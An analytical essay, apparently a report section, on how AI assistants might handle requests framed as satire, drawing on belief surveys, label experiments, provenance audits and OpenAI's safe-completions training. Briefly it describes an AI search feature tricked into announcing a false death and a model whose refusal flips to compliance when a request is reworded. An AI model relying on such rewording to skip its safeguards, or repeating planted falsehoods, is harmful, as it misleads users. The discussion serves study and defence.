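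These explanations were still unverified, and the share of conversations with at least one harmful answer rose when the models asked for them, from 7.9 to 12.2 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4 to 65.0 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of the rise may reflect the length of the conversations, since a model that gives several answers has more chances to give a harmful one. But the difference between the two models suggests that asking for an explanation is much safer with some models than with others.

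Clarifying questions also take time. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to avoid asking them by listing the possible meanings of a request and answering each one. They tested it on questions about short passages and on database searches, where a wrong guess is only annoying. An assistant could use the same approach for Request B, the fake alert about polling day, by offering both the headline about an election office that can't find Tuesday and a sketch about a man who obeys every alert he receives. It couldn't safely include the alert on its own as a third option, because a user who was lying about the satire would take it.

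The assistant's choice of question also affects privacy and fairness. Asking "Who do you work for?" makes the user reveal something personal and favours people with impressive employers. Asking about motives favours fluent writers, including fluent liars, over people working in a second language. It would be better to ask, "If a friend forwards this without your page's name, how will people know it's a joke?" An honest satirist can answer without revealing anything private, and may realise that the piece needs another line. If the user says the picture will have the page's name across the middle, the assistant can add the name itself rather than rely on the user's honesty.

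## How often satire is passed on without its context and believed

A user who tells an assistant that a piece is satire can only guess what strangers will do with it. The size of the risk depends on how often satire is passed on without its context (the stripping rate, *s*) and how often people then believe it (the belief rate, *b*). Well-documented cases show how satire loses its context, and surveys give a rough idea of how many people believe satirical claims, but nobody seems to have measured how often the context is lost.

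### Two fact-checks from September 2026

In an All-In podcast interview published on 15 September 2026, US Vice President JD Vance asked voters to "give us another chance" in the midterm elections. Five days later, a TikTok account called @goodguy.ai posted a video in which a fake Vance admits that "things are bad", calls the war in Iran stupid and asks for "a second chance". The account labelled the video as AI-generated. Just under five hours later, another account posted it on X with the caption "this has 2 million likes on TikTok", which did not indicate that AI had made it. These details come from *Fact Check* (2026) by Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site.

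Even the TikTok label disclosed only the use of AI. The account's profile didn't mention a joke either, and described its owner as an "AI storyteller" and a "Patriot". Lead Stories inferred that the video was a spoof by comparing it with the real interview. One clue is a picture of a couch inside a heart behind Vance's head, which may refer to a false story that his memoir described sex with a couch. The picture was still in the video on X, but only viewers who knew the story would get the joke.

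The other clip was first posted without a parody label. On 19 September the X account @PaulleyTicks shared footage of an Oval Office event, altered to show Donald Trump making kissing faces at Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas. The post began with "BREAKING" and accused Trump of appearing to harass her. The account used the word "parody" only in a reply to its own post, addressed to any "hillbilly Trump voters" who might think the clip was real. In another *Fact Check* (2026), Lead Stories described the account as known for satire, so its followers had a reason to doubt the clip. But a saved copy of the video or a repost of the first message would not include the reply.

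Lead Stories didn't name anyone who believed either video. It also didn't report that either maker had told an AI tool what the video was for, or even that AI had altered the Sanders clip. The two cases are therefore evidence of what happens to framing after publication, but not of how an assistant responds to a claim of satire.

Sometimes the person who copies a video also denies that its label is true. In October 2026 an Instagram user posted an AI-generated video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing, with disclaimers that it was AI. Twelve days later, according to a third *Fact Check* (2026) by Lead Stories, an X account posted it with the words "this isn't AI". The video wasn't satire, but the same could happen to a spoof. The deceiver share, *d*, includes only people who lie to the assistant, so it would exclude somebody who lies about an honest user's work.

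### Three famous reposts

Christopher Kohls's parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement, which led to the lawsuit over California's law, was first posted with more framing than most satire gets. Kohls labelled it a parody, and the YouTube version also had a label for altered or synthetic content, ABC10 reported. Elon Musk shared the video on 26 July 2024, the day Kohls posted it, with only the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. His post had 130 million views by X's count, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Just Shared a Parody Ad With AI-Generated Clone* (2024). By late on 28 July, Musk had made clear that the video was satire and pinned Kohls's original post to his profile.

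Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, thought most people wouldn't take the voice in the advertisement for Harris's. Rob Weissman of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, was certain most would think the video was real, because it fitted what people had already heard about her. Neither cited data. If each of the 130 million views had been by a different person, which isn't believable, a belief rate of 1 per cent would mean 1.3 million people fooled, and 51 per cent would mean 66 million.

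The "Trump Gaza" video lost its context when Trump posted it without a caption. Two filmmakers in Los Angeles, Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, made it in February 2025 while testing an AI video tool called Arcana, after Trump proposed moving Palestinians out of Gaza and turning it into a "Riviera of the Middle East". It shows a resort with bearded dancers in bikinis, a giant golden statue of Trump and banknotes raining on children. Vromen sent it to friends and put it on his Instagram page for about three hours, then removed it because some of the brands he dealt with didn't understand the context. Almost three weeks later, Trump posted it on Truth Social and Instagram, according to NBC10 Boston's *'Trump Gaza' AI video creators*.

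Even people who knew that the golden statue didn't exist could mistake the video's mockery of Trump's plan for an advertisement for it. The most absurd details survived every copy, but they didn't show which it was. According to The Independent, Avital told the Guardian that satire depends on the context people bring to it and "here there was no context". But the makers' own intentions were mixed. Vromen said that he thought Trump's proposal was one of the few forward-looking ideas for the region, and that one aim of the video had been to suggest that "maybe there is a vision behind it". If an assistant had asked him whether the video was satire, he could truthfully have said yes, and the assistant might still not have known what it was satirising.

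Jonathan Yunger, the chief executive of Arcana Labs, which made the tool, took roughly the first position. He said that artists would express themselves and that what people did with the results was up to them. Avital instead called for a ban on using AI for political purposes, according to Reuters' *'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video*.

Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, gave his audience much more help in recognizing that his pictures were fake. In March 2023, while Trump was waiting to learn whether prosecutors would charge him, Higgins used the image generator Midjourney to make 50 pictures of an arrest that hadn't happened. His tweet, quoted by Ars Technica, began "Making pictures of Trump getting arrested". The pictures also had visible faults. Trump wore a police belt in some and had an extra leg in one. In an email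 quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), Higgins said he had assumed people "would realise Donald Trump has two legs, not three".

Fortune (2023) reported that an Instagram post presenting some of the pictures as genuine got more than 79,000 likes. Likes don't prove belief, since people also like things they find funny or wish were true. But whoever wrote the post either believed the pictures were genuine or wanted others to believe it.

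Higgins said that Midjourney appeared to have banned him, and BuzzFeed News found that the word "arrested" no longer worked in prompts, which affected every user. Blocking the word would stop people from faking a senator's arrest, but also from making harmless cartoons about arrests. It would not have prevented the Instagram post, because the pictures were already public.

### Headlines, quotations and AI search

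Text can also lose its context. A satirical X account called @SatireSquadHQ posts fake headlines with the logo of CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. Its profile explains that a red square emoji marks a post as satire. CJME, a Canadian radio station, reported that screenshots of a headline about the United States classing Canada as high risk spread on X, Threads and TikTok. People who hadn't read the profile wouldn't have known what the red square meant, even if a screenshot had included it.

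Journalists mistake satire for fact too. Ian MacIntyre of *The Beaverton*, a Canadian satirical website, invented a quotation in which the American ambassador mused about 500 per cent tariffs on Canadian steel. YourKenora.ca's *Canadian satire writer fools Time Magazine with made up quote* reports that *Time* magazine then used it as fact. The quotation came from a full comic article, but journalists are more likely to lift out a quotation than any other part of an article.

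AI search tools now also repeat satire without its context. In 2022 the Seattle satire site The Needling published a story in which geologists promised readers that Mount Rainier would not erupt during their lifetimes, except possibly at the very end. GeekWire reported that the story began appearing in answers about the volcano after Google introduced AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results.

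In 2024 Janel Comeau wrote a satirical article for *The Beaverton* saying that Cape Breton, an island in Nova Scotia, would get its own time zone, 12 minutes ahead of the mainland. In June 2025 she found that Google's and Meta's AI tools cited her article when asked whether the island had its own time zone, Daily Hive reported. Readers of the original could easily tell it was satire. *Cape Breton to create new, more annoying time zone* calls the zone "incredibly annoying" in its first sentence and quotes the mayor speaking from a pizza restaurant. An answer that repeats only the 12-minute difference omits these signs.

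The joke soon reached the mailing list for maintainers of the time-zone database that many computers use to set their clocks. A member of the public, @dashdashado (2025), shared Comeau's post there and advised everyone to watch for Cape Breton on 1 April 2026.

A newer case resembles Comeau's but was probably meant to deceive, whereas Comeau was writing for people who would get the joke. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes how the search engine's AI feature announced his death in June 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, DuckDuckGo said somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the answer.

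Models may be worse at satire from places that appear less often in their training data. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) had language models explain satirical news from Australia and the United States. The models identified the satirical devices more accurately in the American articles. This pilot study tested explanation, not belief, but if the gap is real, an assistant checking whether its own spoof is obviously a joke will be less reliable when the subject is a council in Tasmania than when it is the White House.

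### How many Americans believed satirical claims

The best measurements of belief come from a survey about false political stories in general, which wasn't designed to study satire. In 2019, Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen of Ohio State University wanted to know which of these stories Americans believed. Every two weeks for six months, they picked the false stories with the most likes, shares and comments on Facebook, and the polling company YouGov asked a panel of more than 800 people about claims from those stories. Of the 120 false claims, 48 came from satire.

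*Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023) analysed answers from 480 of the panellists, all Democrats or Republicans. The researchers rewrote each satirical headline as a plain statement, with no picture, source or joke, and respondents saw only that statement. For example, a headline about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez became a claim that she had pretended not to speak English to avoid questions about her climate plan.

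| Type of claim | Average share answering "definitely true" | Range across claims |
|---|---|---|
| From satire (48 claims) | 7% | Under 3% to about 16% |
| From other false stories (72 claims) | 9% | Under 3% to about 20% |
| Made up by the researchers, in a separate survey after the 2020 election | 4% | About 2% to 5% |

The claims in the last row were made up, so nobody could have read them anywhere. Some people say they believe a claim because it makes the other party look bad, and Poulsen and colleagues use the made-up claims to estimate how common that is. Subtracting that share leaves about 3 per cent who were sincerely certain that an average satirical claim was true, and about 12 per cent for the most widely believed one. The calculation is rough because the two surveys asked different people in different years.

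Certainty is a strict standard, though. The average answer to the satirical claims was 2.35 on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), and random guessing would average 2.5. If only 7 per cent chose 4, at least another 21 per cent or so must have chosen 3, so more than a quarter of the answers leaned towards belief. Many of those people had probably never heard of the story and were guessing, but a voter who leans towards believing a false polling date could still go on the wrong day.

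### Which party believed what

*Maybe you know that article is satire* (Garrett, Bond and Poulsen, Nieman Lab, 2019) reports some of the survey's results by party. For eight of the 23 claims from the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, at least 15 per cent of Republicans answered "definitely true". Democrats more often fell for the nine claims from *The Onion*. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

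The largest published gap between Republicans and Democrats was on a claim from a Babylon Bee headline that invented a quotation about Jews from Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman. About 20 per cent of Republicans and 7 per cent of Democrats were certain that she had said something of the kind. Similar shares of both parties, 7 per cent of Democrats and 6 per cent of Republicans, said it was definitely true that a Democrat in Alabama had proposed compulsory vasectomies for unmarried men.

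The full analysis found a smaller gap between the parties for satirical claims than for other false ones, so the Babylon Bee figures alone don't show that Republicans are bad at recognising satire. People of both parties were also unusually good at rejecting satirical claims that would have helped their own side, perhaps because they find those jokes funnier and so recognise them as jokes. The Omar claim didn't fit that pattern, so an average across 48 claims is a poor guide to any one of them.

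People were more likely to believe claims from popular stories, and this link was stronger for satire. Among stories with about 50,000 Facebook interactions, people were no more likely to reject satirical claims than other false ones. Poulsen and colleagues couldn't tell whether popularity makes satire believable or believable satire becomes popular. If the second is true, the survey overstates how many people believe ordinary satire, because it included only the most popular stories.

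The survey is closer than it first appears to the experience of someone who gets a spoof from a relative, because respondents saw only the bare claim. However, rewriting a headline removes absurdity that a real copy might keep, which makes the claim more believable. In the other direction, asking people whether a claim is true makes them more suspicious than a relative's message does.

### Laughing at Colbert for different reasons

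People can also know that something is satire and still misread it. From 2005 to 2014 the comedian Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative commentator on American television and rarely broke character. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 students a three-minute clip in which Colbert interviewed Amy Goodman, a left-wing radio host, and told her that conservatives were right and liberals were wrong. The students then rated how much they agreed with statements including one that Colbert "pretends to be joking but really means what he says".

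The more conservative the students were, the more they thought Colbert meant what he said, and the more likely they were to think he disliked liberals himself. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny. Once the researchers had allowed for sex, age, party and similar factors, political views explained a modest share, about 6 per cent, of the differences in how sincere the students thought he was.

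Heather LaMarre told WNYC Studios that conservatives understood that Colbert was parodying a conservative, but believed that his real target was liberal thinking. She was correcting journalists' reports that conservatives hadn't realised he was joking. The study therefore gives no percentage of people fooled, and its scores can't be used as a value for *b*. The participants were students at one American university who took part for extra credit, and fewer than 14 per cent called themselves Republicans.

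The students saw the clip with its framing intact, since it came from a comedy programme and almost all of them had watched the show before. So a "satire" label, or an assistant that makes the joke unmistakable, can stop people from believing that an event happened, but they may still think that the author agrees with the character. This hardly matters for the polling-day alert, because a voter needs to know only that the date is false, but it matters a great deal for a racist monologue in a fanatic's voice, which a sympathiser may laugh at and take as support. "Trump Gaza" raised the same problem.

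Neither Poulsen and colleagues nor LaMarre and colleagues tested anything made by AI. The 2019 survey used plain sentences about politicians, with no face or voice, so the results may understate how many people would believe a convincing fake video. They could also overstate it, if people have since learned to distrust videos of politicians saying surprising things.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

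Everyone who reads about satire will have met more examples of people believing it than of people recognizing it. Garrett, Bond and Poulsen mention a large online community devoted to ridiculing people who believed *The Onion*. However many examples the community collects, they leave out the readers who understood the satire, so they can't show how often satire is believed.

Estimating how often satire is passed on without its context requires counting all satire as well as the pieces that lost their context. Suppose satirists in each of two countries publish 100,000 spoofs a year, and 1 per cent lose their context in one country and 30 per cent in the other. If fact-checkers in each country have time to cover only the 20 that spread furthest, both countries will have a list of 20 cases, and nobody could tell from the lists that one country had 1,000 such spoofs and the other had 30,000.

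"Trump Gaza" is an example of how a piece gets onto such a list. NBC found that a few pro-Israel accounts had shared the video after Vromen posted it, but that it had attracted little notice until Trump shared it too. Without his post, it would have been one more spoof that reached a small audience without its context, and no journalist would have asked its makers what they meant.

The lists also leave out many failures. When a follower saves a spoof notice and sends it to a family group, no fact-checker sees it, and a relative who believed it may never find out it was a spoof. The famous cases could overstate how often satire loses its context, because nobody counts the satire that kept it, or understate it, because nobody counts the copies in private chats. The only limit they put on *s* is that it is more than zero.

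A platform could better measure how often satire is passed on without its context by using image matching to track copies of a random sample of satirical posts. This would still miss copies sent in private messages, and nobody has published such a count for satire made with an AI assistant.

### What the evidence does say about *s* and *b*

Satire can lose its context quickly. The Vance video lost its label within five hours, and the Harris advertisement lost its parody notice within a day. As expected, the framing that disappeared was nearly always beside the piece. Details inside the picture stayed, but a couch on a wall or an extra leg helped only people who looked closely and knew what to look for. This is another reason to put the joke in the main claim.

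They also suggest that the rare piece that spreads widely is more of a worry than the average one. If 97 of the 98 stripped pieces in the earlier invented example reach 200 people each, and a celebrity shares the other with a million, that one piece accounts for 98 per cent of everybody who sees a bare copy. Halving *s* would help much less than ensuring that the piece a celebrity shares can't fool anyone. Celebrities are more likely to share a piece that fakes a president than a mock notice about pigeon permits.

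The surveys are more useful for estimating *b*. The earlier example assumed that half the people who saw a bare copy of the polling-day alert would believe it, so honest users' work alone led to 490 lost votes. At the survey's average of 7 per cent, the same copies would lead to about 69 lost votes, and at 16 per cent, the highest figure for any satirical claim, about 157.

Those figures are probably too low for the alert, because an election office changing a date is more plausible than a congresswoman pretending that she can't speak English. But half may be too high, since many voters will have the right date on a card at home. A few per cent of people seem to believe a good joke about a politician, though some jokes fool many more. No one has measured the rate for a deadpan public notice with no joke in it, and an assistant has no reason to assume that it is small.

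## What satire and AI labels do, and whether they stay attached

A deadpan notice may fool many people, but a label could warn them. If everyone who saw a piece also saw and heeded its label, an assistant could credit the user's stated purpose at little risk. Anyone who saw the polling-day alert, for example, would also see the word "satire". If labels don't work or don't stay attached, the piece itself has to be recognizable as a joke or harmless if taken seriously.

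### Satire labels since 2009

Google News asked publishers to tag their own satire in November 2009, according to Nieman Lab's *Google News embraces self-identification of content* (2009). Tagging was voluntary, though Google reserved the right to add tags itself. By 2024, Google was telling publishers that the word "Satire" might appear next to the name of a site that identified itself as satirical, unless Google's algorithms judged the label irrelevant. The label is part of the Google News listing, not the article, so a reader who copies the headline into an email doesn't copy the label with it.

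In 2014 Facebook tried putting "[Satire]" in front of headlines. When a reader clicked on a story from *The Onion* and then went back to the news feed, Facebook offered three related stories and tagged the satirical ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook adds 'satire' tag* reported that the original story carried no tag in the feed, and neither did posts on *The Onion*'s own page. The tag also disappeared when someone saved a story to read later. It therefore appeared mostly to people who had just opened a satirical article, who perhaps needed it least.

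According to *Facebook to Onion readers* (2014), an article in the American journalism magazine CJR, Facebook said that users had asked for a clearer distinction, but it would not list the sites it tagged. The Christian Science Monitor reported that stories from ClickHole, *The Onion*'s sister site, had no tag, but a screenshot in CJR showed tags on both sites. Facebook may have changed the test between the two reports. Either way, a reader couldn't tell whether a missing tag meant that a story was true. CJR's writer, Chris Ip, also complained that a label in front of the headline kills the joke, and Judge Mendez later made the same complaint about California's disclaimer. Ip made an exception for sites that seem to earn their money from readers who miss the joke.

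In an April 2021 test in the United States, Facebook moved the label to the satirist's page. The Next Web (2021) reported that the words "satire page" appeared in grey under the page's name when its posts appeared in the news feed. Users could expand the label to see why it was there, according to Engadget's *Facebook test adds contextual 'labels' to popular pages*. This label was better placed than the 2014 tag because it accompanied the post itself. A screenshot that included the page's name would probably include the label too, but anyone who saved only the picture would lose both.

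X has gone furthest in labeling parody. In January 2025, it introduced a parody label that appeared on an account's profile and on each of its posts, and at first it relied on parody accounts to apply the label themselves, The Hill reported. In April, X began requiring parody accounts to start their names with a word like "parody", even if they already had the label, according to Social Media Today. By June 2026, X required the label, the word at the start of the name, a similar word in the profile and a picture different from the target's. Removing all of these from a screenshot would take quite deliberate cropping. But they are attached to the account, so a clip loses them when someone downloads it and posts it from another account, as the Vance video appeared on X without its TikTok label.

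### Garrett and Poulsen's humour flag

Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen, who also worked on the 2019 survey of false political claims, tested whether a satire label changes what people believe. Ohio State University described their two experiments in *Flagging false Facebook posts as satire helps reduce belief* (2019). In early 2018, 218 American adults rated how much they believed two false claims about the 2016 presidential election. Republicans were more likely to believe the claim that people had cast millions of illegal votes, and Democrats were more likely to believe that Russia had tampered with the vote count to get Donald Trump elected.

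About two weeks later, the participants saw two Facebook posts making the same claims. They had signed in to Facebook for the study and thought the posts came from their own feeds, but the researchers had written the posts and never opened anyone's account. One group saw a flag at the bottom of each post saying that fact-checkers disputed it. A second group's flag said that Facebook users similar to them disputed it, and a third group's said that the post came from a humour, parody or hoax site. A fourth group saw no flag.

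The fact-checkers' flag and the users' flag made no difference. People who saw them believed the claims as much as they had two weeks before, and were still likely to say they would share the posts. People who saw the humour flag were more likely to change their minds and less willing to share. A second experiment, with 610 people from a wider range of backgrounds and a slightly different procedure, had broadly the same results. No flag made beliefs less accurate in either experiment.

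Garrett suspected that the humour flag worked because it explained why someone had posted a false claim. Readers who learn only that a claim is false may still wonder why it was posted. The flag may also have worked because it reported the publisher's own description of itself. Readers who distrust fact-checkers can dismiss their verdict as biased, but it is harder to dispute a publisher's statement that it was joking.

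The result is a little harder to apply because the flag included the word "hoax", which may have caused some of the effect. Few satirists would accept that word on their work. But the posts were sober false claims with a label underneath and no jokes, so they are a good match for Request B, the fake alert about polling day, though not for satire that is already funny.

Fact-checkers' flags don't always seem to fail. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter eight posts each, half of them false. Warnings from fact-checkers, the platform, other users and an AI tool all reduced trust in the false posts, and all except the other users' warnings made people less willing to share them. Horne chose recent claims that would be fairly new to participants, whereas Garrett and Poulsen chose claims that Americans had been arguing about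 for more than a year. It is probably easier to stop people from believing something new than to talk them out of an old belief. This is encouraging for satire labels because a spoof is usually new to the person who sees it, but Horne did not test satire labels.

Poulsen concluded that there is "little reason not to label satire", because the best jokes are still funny when people know they are jokes. *The Onion*'s lawyers would disagree that labelled jokes stay funny. The larger problem is that everyone in the flagged groups had the flag in front of them, so the experiments measured the effect of an attached label and not what happens when a bare copy circulates without one. A label beside the piece helps people who see it on the satirist's own page, but most of them already knew it was a joke. It reduces the harm from bare copies only if it survives sharing often enough to lower the stripping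 rate, *s*.

### Viewers who knew the video was fake

A label that stays attached may still not stop a video from influencing viewers. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on fake confessions. In two of them, Americans watched a one-minute clip in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. In the third, people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake", some read only that deepfakes exist, and some read nothing.

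The table shows the share of viewers who thought the person was guilty and cited the fake video as a reason. Some people in the bribery experiments instead saw a control clip in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

| Experiment | No warning | Warned that deepfakes exist | Warned that this video was a deepfake | Control clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, 2022 | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
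| Bribe, 2023 | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Meat, 2024 | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% | Not tested |

The specific warning clearly helped, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the video. Some of them didn't believe the warning. But among those who thought the video was fake, 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and 50 per cent in the third still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

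These groups were small, some with fewer than 40 people, and the official and the influencer were made up. A participant asked whether a made-up man took a bribe knows only the story, and may treat the video as part of it even after reading that the video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. A voter watching a fake video of Kamala Harris would have other sources of information about her.

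A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. Its two experiments, with 1,250 British participants, both used a fake podcast clip in which a woman accused a local politician of a hit-and-run. Viewers who first read that the clip was probably a deepfake and its content "likely to be false" thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who had never seen the clip. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the clip's effect. The warning stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds, longer than most people will spend on grey text under a page's name.

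Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning removes one answer to the question of who was driving without supplying another, so people keep using the answer they have. This fits Garrett's guess about the humour flag. The label "satire" at least explains why the clip exists, so it might work better than "deepfake", but neither research team compared the two. Clark and Lewandowsky avoided satirical videos partly because it is unclear whether people's reactions to them carry over to serious ones, and it is also unclear whether reactions to serious videos carry over to satirical ones.

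These results matter most when someone asks for a believable confession by a real person, like the named schoolteacher in the earlier example. If half of the people who know the confession is fake still hold it against her, putting the word "satire" on the screen doesn't protect her enough. The assistant would do better to write an absurd confession, such as eating an entire year group's homework, for an invented teacher.

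### "Made with AI" does not mean "joke"

A "made with AI" label describes how somebody produced a picture, while a "satire" label indicates how the audience should take it. An AI label would go on a charity's accurate vaccine leaflet if the charity used AI to illustrate it, but not on a cartoon of a prime minister robbing a bank if the cartoonist drew it without AI. The same label would apply to a satirist's AI-generated fake speech and a fraudster's. It would also give voters little reason to doubt the polling-day alert, since an election office could well use an assistant to draft its genuine notices.

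Platforms have nevertheless put much of their recent effort into AI labels. X added an optional one in March 2026, according to Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026). Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* reported that X introduced its first compulsory AI disclosure the same week. The rule applies only to AI videos of armed conflict by people who share in X's advertising revenue, and they lose 90 days of payments for a first offence. It doesn't cover a fake speech by a president unless the speech involves a war.

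Other companies have begun to penalise AI content. Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, reports that Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed and that LinkedIn gave users a button for reporting posts as "AI slop". Such measures may improve people's feeds, but they could also discourage honest labelling, because a comedian who admits that AI made the whole sketch may reach fewer people than one who doesn't.

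An AI label also doesn't necessarily slow the spread of a piece. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a recent experiment in which such labels made people believe posts less but had little effect on whether they said they would engage with them. That makes some sense for comedy, which people often share because they know it isn't true.

### What a missing label suggests

When a platform labels some false posts, people may assume that the posts without labels are true. Psychologists call this the implied-truth effect, and it can be quite a reasonable mistake. Suppose a news feed contains 1,000 strange headlines, half of them satirical and half real. With no labels, a reader might as well toss a coin. If the platform then labels 400 of the 500 satirical headlines, 600 remain unlabelled and 500 of those are real, so a reader who understands the system should put the chance that an unlabelled headline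 is true at five in six. In general it is

(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + *p* × (1 − *c*)),

where *p* is the fraction of the headlines that are satirical and *c* is the fraction of the satirical ones that the platform labels.

The labels still do more good than harm in this example, if readers heed them. They protect people from 400 spoofs, while the other 100 become at most twice as believable. But the harm is uneven. A platform is more likely to recognise *The Onion* than a teenager's page with 40 followers, so labelling *The Onion*'s spoofs would make the teenager's more misleading. Copies that had lost their labels would also become more misleading.

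The evidence on whether people react this way is mixed. Spearing and colleagues cite research that found the implied-truth effect, and other studies in which warnings about AI made people trust both true and false material less. After reading the deepfake warning, their own participants also trusted the voiceover that introduced the witness less. In the 2023 bribery experiment, the general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered viewers' confidence in the official's guilt even when the video was real footage of an actor. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend against such general warnings. Each participant in these experiments saw only one video, so the experiments couldn't test how a label on one post affects belief in the next.

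Labels added by an assistant could have the same side effect. If a popular assistant stamped "satire" on every spoof it made, people would learn to look for the stamp, and a spoof with its stamp cropped out would look more authentic than if the assistant had never used one. Making the main claim absurd doesn't create this problem, because people don't assume a notice is genuine just because it isn't absurd.

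### What survives an upload

Provenance data was meant to keep labels from getting lost when files are shared. The best-known system, Content Credentials, attaches tamper-proof metadata that records which camera or AI tool produced a file. Platforms can read the metadata and show viewers a label, so in theory the label should reappear wherever someone posts the file.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes an October 2025 test using a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The clip carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, but all eight platforms stripped them. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice. They had to click to open the description to see it, and it called the clip "altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

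Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a bigger audit the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label material made with their own tools.

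By March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator posted more than 200 new images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The outcome depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload. Labelling could be reliable when the tool and the platform worked together. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta did not appear to be adding Content Credentials to images from meta.ai, although it helps to run the coalition behind the standard.

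More recent figures are no better, though they measure different things. In August 2026, Indicator looked for tools that let people check whether a company's AI had made a file. It found them for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one. In October, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reported on a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, flagged 3,379 of the files as containing AI-made media, and only two of those disclosed it. The company benefits from making undisclosed AI look common, and its software will have flagged some files by mistake. But even if half the flags were wrong, only about one file in 1,000 disclosed its use of AI. Advertisers also have commercial reasons for not disclosing AI use that most satirists don't share.

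An honest satirist can also remove the credentials by accident. The Decoder, a technology site, found that Sora's download button kept them in the file, while right-clicking on the video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. A follower who films the screen with a phone also creates a file without the credentials.

Invisible watermarks, which are part of the picture itself, may last longer. When NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, removed the visible watermarks from five images made with Google's Nano Banana Pro, Google's Gemini chatbot still identified all five as AI-made. Gemini did much worse with videos from Sora. Viewers also have to be suspicious enough to ask, and someone who gets a picture from a relative in a family group chat is unlikely to upload it to a chatbot first.

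Even if every platform read every watermark, AI labels would become more reliable but would otherwise have the same limits. A developer could perhaps add a note to the metadata saying that the user had asked for satire. This might save fact-checkers some work, but it would also give liars an official-looking excuse. The note would hardly matter for Request B as a plain text message, because copying a sentence doesn't copy any metadata.

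### A label the assistant prints itself

An assistant can't make a platform show a label, but it can put words inside a picture. In the invented figures used earlier, half the readers of a bare copy believed the polling-day alert, and it led to 590 lost votes. A caption or an account label wouldn't change that number, because the bare copies include neither.

Suppose instead that the user wants the alert as an image, and the assistant prints "satire" across the middle. Suppose the word stays on nine in ten of the honest users' copies that would otherwise have circulated without a label, and one reader in ten still believes a labelled copy. Those labelled copies would lead to about 88 lost votes, and the honest users' remaining unlabelled copies would lead to 49. The liars would edit the word out, so their copies would still lead to 100. The total would be about 237, well under half the original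 figure.

With the headline about an election office that finds Tuesday on the third attempt, the only lost votes would be the 100 caused by liars. A deadpan version of a joke about voting information isn't worth 137 extra lost votes. For a fake film poster or a minister's invented opinion about soup, a printed label would be enough, and the satirist could leave the joke unchanged.

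## How the judgement could be trained and audited

A developer that wants its assistant to answer Request B with the headline about the election office, rather than the bare alert, has to train the model to prefer that answer and then check that the preference holds for spoofs that weren't in the training. Both steps depend heavily on how much of the conversation the grader reads.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

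Developers long trained models to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, showed how this can go wrong. When a request for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance read like an engineering exercise, o3, an OpenAI model trained that way, answered in full. When the request began "Tell me how to light", o3 refused, although both versions asked for the same information. With such a model, a claim of satire could also turn a refusal into an answer just by changing the wording.

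OpenAI's replacement, which it used to train GPT-5, scores the answer itself. Training begins with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a restricted answer that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. One grading model scores each answer's safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe breach of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

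*r* = *h* × *s*.

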